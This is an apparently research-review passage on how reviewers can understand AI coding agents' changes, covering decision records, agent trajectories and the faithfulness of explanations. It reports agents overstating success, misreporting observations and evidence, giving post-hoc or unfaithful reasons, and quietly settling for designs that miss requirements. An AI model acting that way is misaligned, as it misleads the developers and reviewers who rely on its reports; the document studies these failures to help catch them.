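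These records are meant for decisions that shape a system's structure, interfaces or dependencies, so few teams would write one for a five-second delay. The reasons for smaller decisions may be found in review discussions. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Design-Aware Code Review in the Linux Kernel* (2026) presents a way to extract "decision cases" from old review threads. Each case contains the problem, the code pattern that raised it, the alternatives with their trade-offs, and the justification. Extracting them takes some work because one thread can contain several design questions, and one question can span many replies and several versions of the code. The method also requires that people debated the decision in public, which may not happen when an agent makes it alone.

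Newer proposals involve recording decisions during AI-assisted work. *Lore* (2026) uses the term "Decision Shadow" for the constraints, rejected alternatives and doubts that are lost when a project keeps only the diff, and proposes storing them in commit messages. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) presents a tool that asks the programmer design questions during the work, saves the decisions in a "Decision Bank" and ties them to tests. Five participants in its user study found the chat history of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, harder to understand than the Decision Bank. A programmer who takes part in a decision can also answer for it later, whereas reviewers of AI-written code often have nobody who can. However, the questions didn't always get participants to engage, and a decision approved without thought provides only a weak reason for a choice.

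### Recording which failure changed each line

*TraceCoder* (Alssadi, Syed and colleagues, 2026) records repairs automatically, so nobody has to decide what to record. Its agent writes a program, has a model create tests, runs them and repairs the failures for up to six rounds. Whenever a repair changes a snippet of code, the system stores the old version, the failing test, the round, the error text and the model's explanation of the cause. A reader can hover over a line in a browser to see its history, and colours mark the lines that changed most.

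In one example, a program that prints Roman numerals fails a test because it prints 4 as IIII instead of IV. The record links this failure to the corrected table of numerals, so a reader who asks why the table has an entry for 4 can see the failed test. The error text comes directly from the test run, not from the model.

The explanation beside it, however, comes from a model and can be wrong. In the same example, Alssadi and colleagues report that the number 3999 exposed a mistake in the program's loop. But the loop they print already handles 3999 correctly, and the fix suggested in its comment would produce wrong numerals. They describe their examples as illustrative, not exact, so this may just be a mistake in the paper. A reader who saw such a diagnosis next to a real test failure would have little reason to doubt it.

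The system was tested on 30 small, single-file Python tasks. With the better of two sets of models, an average of only 30% of the snippets had a repair record. The history can't explain a choice in the agent's first draft unless a later test led the agent to change it. The system also copies one explanation to every snippet that changes in the same round, including any that the agent only reformatted. Some of the generated tests expected wrong answers, so a recorded failure may be the true cause of a change without being a good reason for it.

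### AutoSD and explanations made of debugging steps

An earlier system recorded the ideas it rejected as well as those it kept. Kang, Yoo and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging*, built AutoSD to imitate a careful programmer looking for a bug. It starts with faulty code and a test that fails because of the fault, and then works as follows:

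1. A language model proposes a hypothesis about the bug, predicts what would happen if it were true, and writes an experiment to test it. The experiment is either a debugger command or a trial edit.
2. Ordinary software runs the experiment and returns the result.
3. The model compares the result with the prediction and marks the hypothesis as supported, rejected or undecided.
4. The loop repeats until the model decides that it has enough information or completes three rounds. The model then writes a fix.

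The developer can read these steps as an explanation of the fix. Kang and colleagues contrast this with commit message generation, which explains a change after it is made. AutoSD reaches its conclusions before it writes the fix, and includes them in the text the model uses to write it. The system removes rejected hypotheses from that text because this led to better fixes, but it can still show them to the developer. Reaching the conclusions first makes it more likely that the stated reasons shaped the fix, although a model can write down a reason that doesn't affect what it does next.

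On a set of 200 bugs, 73% of runs with real debugger results produced a fix that passed the tests. This fell to 63% when Kang and colleagues let the model invent the debugger's output, which can look much like real output on the page. The model's signal that it had finished debugging also became misleading. Fixes that followed the signal were 12.4 percentage points more likely to pass with real results, but 11 points less likely with invented ones.

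Twenty participants then each judged whether six fixes were correct, three of them with AutoSD's explanation. Accuracy was higher with explanations for seven of the study's 12 fixes and lower for two, with no significant change in the time taken. For one of those two, the participants who judged the fix incorrectly had accepted AutoSD's reasoning without much scrutiny. Only about five people judged each fix with an explanation and about five without, so chance could account for many of these differences. Only one of the six professional developers was satisfied with the explanations. Professionals wanted them connected to the specification or the business purpose, which a record of debugging steps doesn't contain.

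### Should the agent that did the work explain it?

The agent that wrote the code has the most information about it, but it may judge its own work too favorably. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rated their own patches as more correct than identical patches attributed to other models. An independent narrator, such as a different model or a fresh session of the same one, has no earlier answer to justify, but it starts with less information about the code.

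Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested whether a fresh session finds more errors than the original session. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, which contained 150 planted errors. The F1 score, which balances precision and recall, was 28.6% for a fresh session that saw only the finished work, 27.1% for a single review in the original session, and 21.7% for a second review in the original session. Chance could explain the small gap between the fresh session and the single review. Song first reported a clear advantage for the fresh session over the single review, then withdrew the claim after averaging several runs and excluding one with unverifiable records.

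A fresh session that also received the original instructions scored 23.8%, lower than the one without them, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Extra context therefore doesn't automatically improve a review. Song measured error-finding, not explanation, so these results are only indirect evidence about which narrator to choose, and they give little support for relying on independence alone.

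A system can also combine the two by giving an independent narrator the record of the work. In the retry example, a second model could read about the failed test and explain the five-second limit correctly. It could also point out that the agent never compared the delays with the time the checkout page allows. The agent is unlikely to mention this omission if it never noticed it.

### What a trajectory contains

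The fullest record of this kind is the agent's trajectory. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, write it as a sequence:

τ = ⟨u₀, (m₁, c₁, o₁), …, (mₖ, cₖ, oₖ), m_final⟩

Here *k* is the number of rounds, and m_final is the agent's closing message. The table shows what each part could contribute to a tour of the retry change.

| Part of the trajectory | What it usually contains | In the retry example |
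|---|---|---|
| Request (u₀) | The task and its constraints | "Add retries to the payment client" |
| Agent's messages (m) | Plans, reasons, assumptions and claims of completion | A plan to limit each delay so that the test will pass |
| Tool calls (c) | Searches, file reads, edits and test commands | The edit that adds the limit and the command that reruns the test |
| Observations (o) | Retrieved code, errors and test output | The test failing at 20 seconds, then passing |

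Messages give the agent's view of its work, and observations give the results of its actions. A reader who compares them can find assumptions that the agent never tested. In one of the study's examples, an agent assumed that users' custom conversion rules would still apply, but a reviewer's check showed that they didn't.

A trajectory also has gaps. The agent may choose a setting's name or a loop's structure without writing down why, so the record contains only the edit. Trajectories are long and mix useful events with command output and abandoned code. They may also contain passwords or restricted files, so Luo and colleagues recommend access controls and a scan for secrets before anyone shares them.

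### Do reviewers find more problems with the trajectory?

To answer this, Luo and colleagues needed changes that had both trajectories and review comments. They found few human comments on public changes with recorded agent sessions, so they created their own data. They took 113 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark built on 91 real code repositories, and gave each to three coding agents, which used GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. This produced 339 implementations, each with its trajectory.

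Each DeepSWE task comes with a reference solution that the agents never saw. GPT-5.6 Sol compared every implementation with the task description and this solution, then wrote comments on the problems it found. These 882 reference comments served as the answer key.

The team first tried a similar method on 100 human-written pull requests, using a model to compare the first version of each with the merged one. The method recovered an average of 81.22% of the 126 comments that human reviewers had made. This result is reassuring, but the test was easier because the authors had revised those pull requests after receiving the comments. A DeepSWE reference solution is a separate answer to the same task, so some of its differences from an agent's code may be design choices rather than defects.

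Two review tools, Codex CLI and GitHub Copilot CLI, then examined the implementations, both using GPT-5.6 Sol. Each tool reviewed three sets of code, which gave six configurations. In every condition, the reviewer could inspect the diff and the repository. The conditions differed in what else the reviewer received and how it used that material.

The main measure was recall, the share of reference comments that the reviewer also raised. If task *i* has *Gᵢ* reference comments and the reviewer matches *Cᵢ* of them, recall for a configuration is ΣCᵢ / ΣGᵢ over all 113 tasks. The table gives the mean over the six configurations. The third column covers only the 51 comments that explained why an implementation failed DeepSWE's own tests.

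| Condition | Mean recall | Recall on comments that explain a failed task | Median cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff only | 23.03% | 22.90% | $0.36–0.56 |
| Full trajectory, with no special procedure | 25.87% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Code first, then the trajectory to challenge the first assessment | 27.08% | 32.49% | $0.71–1.06 |
| Full trajectory, from which the reviewer first selects useful evidence | 27.83% | 31.65% | $0.60–0.91 |
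| Messages only, without tool calls or results | 29.03% | 30.81% | $0.45–0.60 |
| Evidence-linked map | 30.35% | 40.40% | $1.13–2.06 |

Simply making the full trajectory available helped in four of the six configurations and slightly lowered recall in the two where GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the code. The reviewers retrieved only about 10% of the trajectory text, so most of it could not have affected them.

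The messages written by the user and the agent led to higher recall on their own than the full record did, at close to the cost of a diff-only review. A reviewer can read them without searching through command output. This suggests that the agent's running commentary is worth keeping for a tour, even when a system can't process everything else. However, the reviewers could check the commentary against the code, so they didn't have to rely on it alone.

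### How the evidence-linked map works

In the method with the highest mean recall, the reviewer turns the trajectory into questions before it looks at the code. It lists the requirements from the user's request, then builds a map of facts and questions, citing the trajectory events behind each one. It keeps what the agent observed separate from possible interpretations. For each priority question, it gives a place in the code, a case where the code might fail, and a small check that would answer the question.

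The reviewer then runs at most ten focused checks without changing the map. It also inspects the code independently, to catch problems that show no sign in the trajectory.

One of the tasks involved FastAPI, a framework for building web services in Python. FastAPI developers group the addresses a service responds to into routers, and they can put one router inside another. The task was to add settings for automatic responses to two kinds of web request, one of them called OPTIONS. The OPTIONS setting can be on, off or unspecified. If an inner router's setting is unspecified, it should use the setting of the router that contains it.

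The trajectory showed that the coding agent had trouble with this rule earlier. A test failed because it got a refusal (code 405) instead of a successful response (code 200). The agent repaired the code, and all 11 tests in the group passed. A walk-through could truthfully have cited those passing tests as evidence that the settings worked.

The repair prompted further questions in the map. One was whether the rule still held when routers were nested or reused, with a pointer to `include_router`, the function that copies one router's addresses into another. The reviewer tried a simple case, putting a child router inside a middle router, leaving the setting unspecified for both, and turning it on where the middle router joined the main application. The application should have returned a successful response, but it returned 405.

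The diff showed why. When the code copied the child's addresses into the middle router, it found no setting and stored "off". At the next level, it gave this stored "off" priority over the outer "on", because a missing setting now looked the same as a deliberate "off". The trajectory had suggested where to look, but the proof of the defect came from the experiment and the code.

Luo and colleagues examined 678 maps with 4,928 questions, and 98.74% of the questions cited something in the trajectory beyond the user's request. These citations show the questions' stated sources, but not how many questions needed the trajectory. The map also missed problems that other reviews caught. For GPT-5.5's code under Codex CLI, the map and the diff-only review found 71 of the same reference comments, the map alone found another 58, and the diff-only review alone found another 28.

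### How much of the gain comes from the trajectory?

The diff-only reviewers didn't receive the task description, but all the others did, because it is part of the trajectory. This could explain a good deal of the improvement, since a reviewer can't easily notice a missing requirement without knowing the requirements. The study had no reviewers who received only the diff and the task description, so its results don't separate the effect of the description from the effect of the rest of the trajectory.

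All the trajectory methods had the description, so its absence can't explain the differences among them. The gap between 25.87% with the full trajectory and 30.35% with the map therefore suggests that how a reviewer uses the record matters. Some of that gap may come from processing more text, though, since the map method used 2.81 to 6.18 times as much input text as diff-only review. The map's lead over messages is also uncertain. When the team ran every method three times in one configuration, the map and the messages tied at 36.71%, compared with 27.14% for the diff alone.

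Recall doesn't measure false alarms, and the team didn't check how many of the reviewers' other comments were correct. On GPT-5.6 Sol's code, the reviewers with the map made fewer comments than the diff-only reviewers but matched more of the reference comments, so they weren't simply raising more points. Even with the map, reviewers missed about 70% of the reference comments.

The study also relies heavily on one model. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a third of the implementations, produced the reference comments, carried out all the reviews and decided which comments matched. Any blind spot it has could affect both the reviews and the reference comments. No people reviewed the agents' code in the experiment, and a developer may read a trajectory, or a map made from one, differently from a model.

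## What makes an explanation faithful rather than merely plausible?

A model that has the full trajectory can still give the wrong reason for a choice, and the wrong reason may read as well as the right one. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that led the model to its output. They give the example of a text generator trained on explanations written by people. It learns to produce what a person would write, but nothing in its training ties that text to how the model reached a decision.

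Readers can't judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it. If they already knew how the model reasoned, they wouldn't need the explanation, so their ratings measure plausibility. Explanations that help readers make better decisions aren't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it because the highlights look sensible only beside correct answers, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Similarly, a code tour that happened to be clear for good changes and muddled for bad ones would help reviewers even if it gave none of the model's actual reasons for the changes.

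Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is simpler than the process it describes, so a determined critic can always find a case where it fails. They propose asking how faithful a method is, and for which tasks and inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this graded view and requires that a check be able to prove the explanation wrong. In a tour, "No delay exceeds five seconds" is more useful than "The new delays make payments more robust" because a check could more easily prove it wrong.

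### The code, the record and the decision

A walk-through contains several kinds of statement, often within one sentence, and each needs different evidence. It is faithful to the code if it correctly describes what the changed code does. It is faithful to the record if it correctly describes what the agent did, ran and observed. It is faithful to the decision if the reason it gives made a difference to the choice.

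The retry change shows that each can hold without the others. Its five delays add up to 17 seconds, and the agent limited each delay to five seconds only after a checkout test that allows 20 seconds had failed. Suppose that the failure was the real reason the agent added the limit, and that the agent had noted at the start that long delays rarely help but still wrote its first version without a limit. The table gives three invented explanations of the limit.

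| Explanation | The code | The record | The decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No delay exceeds five seconds. I took the limit from the payment provider's guide." | Faithful | Unfaithful: the agent never opened a guide | Unfaithful |
| "I noted early on that long delays rarely help, so I kept the total wait to five seconds." | Unfaithful: the total is 17 seconds | Faithful: the note exists | Unfaithful: the note had no effect |
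| "I shortened the delays to 12 seconds in total because of the checkout test, which passed first time." | Unfaithful: the total is 17 seconds | Unfaithful: the test failed first | Faithful |

All three sound reasonable. A reviewer could correct the totals by reading the code, and the accounts of the guide and the test by searching the trajectory. The reviewer couldn't determine from either source whether the early note influenced the agent.

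### A recorded belief that the code contradicts

A real example comes from Luo and colleagues' study of trajectories. The task was to add partial structuring to cattrs, a Python library that turns plain data such as dictionaries into typed objects. Partial structuring keeps the fields that convert correctly and reports errors for the rest. Developers can also register a hook, a function that cattrs should call whenever it builds an object of a particular type.

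At the eighth step of its run, the coding agent wrote that it would add a separate conversion path and leave the existing one alone, because the existing code was built to convert either everything or nothing. It said the new path could still pass individual fields to the registered hooks, and that this "preserves custom hook behavior".

The reviewing agent tested that belief. It registered a hook for a type named `Inner` that ignores its input and always returns `Inner(999)`, so any other result would mean cattrs had not called the hook. With "1" as the input, the existing `structure` method correctly returned `Inner(999)`. The new `partial_structure` method returned `Inner(1)` because it converted the "1" directly instead of calling the hook. A reviewer who tried the same input without a custom hook would have seen nothing wrong, since `Inner(1)` is the normal result.

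A tour could base several different claims on the agent's message. "The agent planned to keep using registered hooks" is faithful to the record. "The new path preserves custom hooks" states that plan as a fact, and is false of the code. "The agent chose a separate path partly because it expected hooks to keep working" may well be faithful to the decision, because a false belief can still be the real reason for a choice. However, the trajectory doesn't show whether the agent would have chosen differently without that belief.

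*From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) describes a similar mistake. An agent wrote in its chain of thought, the text it produces while reasoning, that the existing code already mapped every field of the form `ITEMn.EMAIL`. The code mapped only the first two, and the paper attributes the agent's incorrect patch to this false belief. If the paper is right, a tour that repeated the belief would explain the agent's decision correctly but misinform the reviewer about the code.

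An explanation can describe code wrongly even when the labels attached to it are correct. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) describes an experiment that trained models to tie their explanations to checkable claims about a program, such as how its running time grows with its input. In one version, the models' structured labels were 100% accurate, but their fluent prose described a different algorithm from the one in the code. In the examples the researchers reviewed, the prose gave the right class of running time only about 18% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three classes. The sentences in a walk-through therefore need to be checked separately, even if its labels and line numbers are correct.

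### Measuring whether a reason made a difference

Faithfulness to the decision is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. If *A* is the choice and *R* is the stated reason, the size of the reason's effect is:

effect = P(*A* when *R* holds) − P(*A* when *R* does not hold)

To estimate it for the retry change, a researcher could give the agent the same request 40 times. In 20 runs, the checkout test would allow 20 seconds, as before. In the other 20, it would allow 60 seconds, long enough for the first version, with its 31 seconds of delays, to pass. The researcher would count the runs in each group in which the agent limits the delays.

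Suppose the agent limits its retry delays in 18 of the 20 runs with the strict test and in 17 of the 20 with the relaxed one. The effect is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. The agent nearly always sets a limit, perhaps because retry code commonly does, so "because the checkout test failed" explains little. The agent could give the same explanation if the count with the relaxed test were 4, but then the effect would be 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70, and the explanation would be a good one.

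Twenty runs on each side leave a wide margin of error. A rough 95% interval is −0.15 to 0.25 for the first result and 0.48 to 0.92 for the second. The second effect is clearly real, but the first could be modest or zero.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) measured a difference of this kind by asking a model multiple-choice questions 100 times with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and 100 times without. A hint counted as effective if it raised the probability of the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points. Comparing probabilities reveals more than checking whether the model's most likely answer changed. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) points out that such a check would count a shift from 49% to 51% but ignore a much larger one from 1% to 49%.

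The result also depends on how the researcher describes the choice. The failed test may explain why the delays have a limit, but not why the limit is five seconds. The test would still have passed with a limit of six seconds, which makes the delays add up to 19 seconds, but it would have failed with a limit of seven, which brings the total to 21. Giving the test as the reason for "five" in a tour is therefore a slight overstatement.

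### Where the measure can mislead

A small effect doesn't prove that a reason was irrelevant, because two reasons may each be enough to produce the same result. Suppose the shop's repository also contains a guideline against long waits. The agent sets a limit in 18 of 20 runs when it has both the strict test and the guideline, in 17 when the test is relaxed, in 18 when the guideline is missing, and in 3 when it has neither. Relaxing the test alone changes the result by only 0.05. Without the guideline, though, the strict test raises the share from 3 in 20 to 18 in 20, an effect of 0.75. The researcher therefore has to vary the reasons together as well as one at a time, and can do so only for reasons that someone has thought of.

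Changing one reason may also change the task in other ways. An agent that reads a test allowing 60 seconds might conclude that customers are willing to wait a minute. The experiment would then measure the effect of that conclusion as well as the failure. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) states the required assumption that a researcher can change each factor without affecting the others. This is easier to do with a job applicant's age in a short paragraph, one of the paper's examples, than with a test in a repository where other code and documents refer to the same limit.

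A researcher can instead alter the agent's written reasoning and let the agent continue from there. This tests whether the agent's choice depended on that reasoning, which is possible only if the agent wrote it before choosing. Siegel and colleagues distinguish this from whether an explanation reflects the factors behind a choice. A tour written after the work can't have influenced the code, so researchers can test only whether the circumstances it cites did.

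Editing the reasoning has problems too. Macar and colleagues found that models often bring back a deleted idea a few sentences later, so deleting it once may understate its importance. They kept regenerating the text until the idea no longer came back. They also found that handwritten insertions changed decisions less than sentences with a similar meaning that the model had produced at that point. The models often ignored the handwritten sentences or soon overwrote them.

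Even a perfect experiment describes only a tendency across runs. In the example with an effect of 0.70, the agent limited its delays in 4 of 20 runs without the strict test. At face value, those counts suggest that about 4 of the 18 limited runs with the strict test might have had a limit anyway, and nothing shows whether the run under review is one of them. Testing one reason for one choice would also cost about $26 for 40 runs, based on the average of $0.644 per task that *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports for one agent on DeepSWE, the benchmark that includes the cattrs task.

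### Leaving out the reason that mattered

An explanation can mislead without containing a false sentence. Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, now an old model, which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 trials, it chose candidate B 74% of the time when B was a woman. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and kept everything else the same, it chose B 30% of the time. By the measure above, gender had an effect of 0.44, yet none of the explanations mentioned it. They cited age, skills and personality, which implied that gender played no part.

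Siegel and colleagues note that an explanation that repeated its whole input would never omit an important factor, but it wouldn't tell the reader which factors were important. A tour that listed every event in the trajectory would have the same fault. Matton and colleagues use a score that accounts for both problems. For each factor, they estimate its effect on the model's answers and how often the explanations present it as influential, then calculate the correlation between the two. A model scores lower if its explanations leave out a strong influence or cite a weak one.

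A code tour can be accurate and still mislead if it leaves out something the agent didn't do. For example, "The delays double up to a limit of five seconds, and all the tests pass" may match both the code and the record. But a reader could easily assume that the waiting time suits the checkout page, whose 15-second timeout the agent never considered. A tour can't list everything the agent failed to check, but it should mention any omission that would change what the reviewer inspects or approves.

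Readers also infer intent from an explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2021) argues that explaining behaviour involves both identifying its causes and attributing intent to it, and that a faithful account of the causes can still mislead readers about intent. For example, "I limited the delays because the checkout test failed" may be exactly right about the cause, but a reviewer might infer that the agent was concerned about customers at the checkout when it was only trying to get the test to pass.

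Some omissions come from brevity. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) had small models produce many explanations for the same question and measured how often at least one was faithful about a hint. For hints that gave a professor's opinion, one model reached nearly 90% with 16 explanations, far above its rate with a single explanation. For two less natural hints, such as one hidden in metadata, extra explanations made little difference. The paper concludes that many of the professor cases look like incomplete explanations, not unfaithful ones. That distinction is fair when assessing a model, but a reviewer normally reads only one walk-through, so a fact that would appear only in another version is still missing from the one they read.

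### When is a good justification enough?

One could object that reviewers don't need the agent's real reasons. People rarely record their own accurately, and a sound argument for the code may be more useful than an account of how it was written. Parnas and Clements made the classic case for this view in *A Rational Design Process* (1986). They argued that nobody designs software in a fully rational way, because customers don't know exactly what they want, important details emerge only during the work, designers make mistakes or favour ideas they already had, and outside events overturn earlier decisions. They still advised teams to "fake" a rational process by writing the documents that an ideal process would have produced. If the design changes, the team should rewrite the documents as if the new design had been the plan all along.

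They compared this to mathematics. A mathematician may find a proof after many false starts but publishes a simpler one, because readers care whether the theorem is true, not how it was discovered. Readers of software documentation, they wrote, "want to understand the programs, not to relive their discovery". They also criticised documentation written in the order its author thought of things, because readers can't find what they need in it. A raw trajectory has the same weakness. As evidence that their method works, they cited a requirements document that testers and maintainers were still using years after it was written, though this was a single example from their own work.

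The comparison with mathematics holds when the reader can check the argument. A reviewer can add up the delays, see that the total of 17 seconds is less than the 20 the test allows, and accept that justification even if the agent never did the sum. *Abductive Vibe Coding (Extended Abstract)* (2026) extends this idea to AI-written programs, proposing that an agent supply a rationale made of separate claims about its program that serves as a checklist. Software could check some of the claims automatically, and the researchers are building support for this in Lean, a tool for writing and checking formal proofs. A reviewer can use such a rationale to check the program even if it isn't the agent's actual reasoning.

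A tidied-up account can't replace the record where the argument depends on past events, and Parnas and Clements made an exception for this. Their policy was to document every alternative they had considered and rejected, with the reasons for both. A team can harmlessly tidy up the order of its decisions, but if it invents a rejected alternative, a later maintainer may avoid an approach that nobody tried. In the double-charging example, "locking the customer's record made the tests time out" is useful only if the agent really tried locking and saw the tests time out.

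The actual reason matters most when the agent has made a doubtful judgement that a good justification would hide. Wang and Zhang found such a case in the same cattrs task, this time with an agent that used DeepSeek V4 Flash. The task also required a `refine` method, which takes new data and repairs the fields that failed "while preserving structured fields", meaning those that already converted correctly.

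The agent first considered applying the new data only to the failed fields, which would have met the requirement. But a failed field that the new data didn't cover would then have lost its original error message. To keep that message, which the task didn't require, the agent decided to merge all the original input with the new data. This could overwrite the good fields, which the agent's reasoning described as "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The code failed two of the 69 tests.

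A plausible explanation for merging would be that it keeps the original errors for fields that still need repair. This is true of the code and was part of the agent's reason, but it leaves out the agent's doubt about whether the design met the requirement, which would have shown a reviewer what to check.

Wang and Zhang call this pattern specification satisficing. The agent considers a choice that meets a requirement, then settles for one that doesn't, for a reason it finds acceptable. It may reinterpret the requirement, assume that some situations won't arise, accept a weaker version, or decide that two requirements conflict. To find these choices before the agent wrote any code, the researchers posed as the task's maintainers and asked it where it had concluded that a requirement could be handled differently, and why. They then told the agent that the message hadn't come from the maintainers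 and had it check each reported choice against the task.

With GPT-5.6-Luna, the agent reported such choices, including some it was still unsure about, in 61 of 113 tasks. Two other AI agents classified the reports, and a researcher settled only their disagreements, so the count is approximate. The reports are also the agent's own account, and nobody used repeated runs to test whether the stated reasons drove the choices. They do seem to have been useful, since the full procedure raised the share of tasks solved from 44.25% to 50.22% over four runs.

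In a single-run comparison, the agent using the procedure solved 49.6% of the tasks when the question included the story about the maintainers, but only 43.4% when it didn't, the same as with no procedure at all. Wang and Zhang attribute this to an agent having nothing to report about a choice it has already accepted.

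## How often do coding agents misdescribe their own work?

Estimates of how often agents misdescribe their work range from 1.7% to 37%, depending on which text researchers examine and how much error they count as a misdescription. The highest figure comes from work reports, in which agents describe what they did and achieved. A developer who hands over a task and comes back an hour later may read little else, and a system that writes tours may also rely on these reports.

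### What do agents get wrong?

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) looked for false or unsupported claims in real conversations between developers and agents. The conversations come from *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of coding sessions that developers agreed to log. In one session, an agent tried to repair a database with missing tables. It added calls to a routine that creates tables and reported that the tables would now exist before other code accessed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent did not find the cause until the user complained: the routine discarded every command because each began with a comment.

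Yang and colleagues collected cases like this one, in which a user disputed a claim and the agent then admitted the problem. They sorted 339 such claims into four categories and set aside another 56 because the records didn't show what had happened. Some claims belong to more than one category, so the percentages add up to slightly more than 100%.

| Category | What goes wrong | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
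| Overstated success | The agent claims to have delivered more than it did | 235 | 69.3% |
| Misreported observations | The agent gets a number, an action or the result of a check wrong | 45 | 13.3% |
| Faulty technical explanations | The agent presents a guess as an established cause, or states a wrong rule | 42 | 12.4% |
| Misattributed evidence | The agent credits real work or a real result to the wrong source, object or version | 28 | 8.3% |

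A typical case of overstated success involved a pull request with merge conflicts. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to a new branch in the main repository, while the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy, so the pull request still had its conflicts. In 110 claims, including this one, some required part of the work was missing or wrong. In 71, the code didn't behave as promised under some condition, and in 56 the agent treated an intermediate step as proof of the final effect.

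Some of the misreported observations are simple counting errors. One agent created four to-do files and reported that the number of pending tasks had risen from 6 to 14, but the folder held 10.

One agent gave a faulty explanation of why an app played no sound. An assessment it had delegated suggested that one part of the audio code might not be receiving a signal, but the agent's final report stated as fact that this part produces a stream with no audio. That part may have been the cause, but nothing in the records singled it out.

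Misattributed evidence can be harder to spot because the evidence is real. One agent pushed a fix and told the user it was "already on that PR". The fix was on the branch, but the team had merged the pull request more than an hour before the agent wrote the fix, so the merged code didn't include it.

These shares cover only errors that a user noticed and an agent admitted. A user who restarts a server soon learns that a fix has failed, but may never learn that the agent was wrong about why a successful fix worked. The shares could therefore be too high for overstated success and too low for faulty explanations. The undercount of faulty explanations matters for walk-throughs, which consist largely of explanations.

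All four categories concern what the software does or what happened during the work. Yang and colleagues didn't test whether an agent's stated reason for a choice was the real one.

### Genuine work beside a false claim

The agents in these cases had usually done real work. The 225 tests did pass, and the four to-do files did exist. The agents often went wrong by drawing too broad a conclusion from a true result.

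One agent rebuilt a plugin for OpenCode, a coding tool, and tested whether it would start. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, but it used a simulated client instead of OpenCode's actual services. The agent reported that the plugin "should start normally", but it hung the next time the user tried it. Yang and colleagues suggest that a faithful report would have given the test result, mentioned the simulated client, and said that nobody had yet checked startup in OpenCode itself.

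In another case, an agent ran a tool that checks code for errors, but filtered the output down to a line showing 236 files checked and no fixes applied. The agent reported "All clean". A later check found a formatting error and showed that the same line can appear alongside warnings. That line would probably have satisfied a reviewer who asked for proof.

Passing tests are therefore weak evidence that a report is accurate as a whole. They support only the claims they check, and an agent can succeed at a task while misdescribing how it did so.

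### How many work reports contain an unfaithful claim?

Yang and colleagues estimated this from a separate sample that didn't depend on anyone having complained. They picked 500 sessions at random and took one complete report from each session that had one. After they removed reports that were out of scope or couldn't be classified, 435 remained. Of these, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 33% to 42%.

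One researcher compared each report with the conversation and tool records that came before it, and another verified the labels. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the evidence contradicted it or if it went identifiably beyond what the records established, but not merely because a test was missing. Some of the unsupported claims may have been true, so the 37.24% may include reports with no false statements. The count probably also missed some unfaithful claims, because the researchers left claims unresolved when they lacked the evidence to judge them, and reports with only unresolved claims still counted among the 435.

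Of the 162 affected reports, 62 had one unfaithful claim, 43 had two, and 57 had three or more. The paper gives no rate for individual claims, but the accuracy figures for FaithDetector, a checking tool the team tested on the same labels, imply one. They fit 484 unfaithful claims out of the 2,356 that had a definite label, or about one in five.

The 2,356 claims came from 409 reports, an average of nearly six each. If every claim had the same one-in-five chance of being unfaithful, about three-quarters of reports with six claims would contain at least one unfaithful claim. The actual share is half that, so the errors must be concentrated in some of the reports, perhaps partly because longer reports contain more claims. A reviewer who finds one unfaithful claim has good reason to check the rest of that report.

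The sample covers only public repositories whose developers chose to log their sessions. Claude Code accounted for 85% of *SWE-chat* sessions in the April 2026 release and 68.8% in the much larger September version. The rate could be quite different for other agents or inside companies.

### What happens after a user objects?

Yang and colleagues also followed 286 of the disputed cases from the first faulty report to the last activity that dealt with it. On average, this took 4.29 further user turns, 35 tool calls, and 12.71 minutes of recorded time while the agent responded or ran tools. A few long cases raised the averages. The medians were three turns and 5.57 minutes, but one case in ten took more than 32 minutes. These times exclude periods when the agent was waiting for the user, so they leave out most of the user's own reading and testing.

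The to-do case shows why a small error can take several steps to correct. The user asked how 6 had suddenly become 14. The agent recounted the files and corrected the number in a project record, but the correction had to go through a pull request before it reached the user. In the case of the misplaced merge, the agent first pushed to the wrong place again. It then worked out which repository the pull request was reading from, pushed the work there and checked that the conflicts were gone.

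Much of that second effort would have been necessary even if the agent had reported that the merge wasn't finished, so the figures measure the total effort of dealing with the problem, not the extra effort caused by the false report.

Users were also unhappier in these conversations. A model labelled 40.28% of their messages as dissatisfied, compared with 17.90% in other sessions, and the researchers reviewed the labels. Without the messages that first raised the problem, the share was still 30.71%. But Yang and colleagues didn't match the two groups by how well the software was working, so broken software, rather than what the agent said about it, may explain some of the difference.

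### Pull request descriptions that don't match the code

A reviewer who wasn't part of the conversation sees the pull request description instead of the work report. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 such descriptions by five agents, all from GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. They gave each description a score between 0 and 1:

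score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

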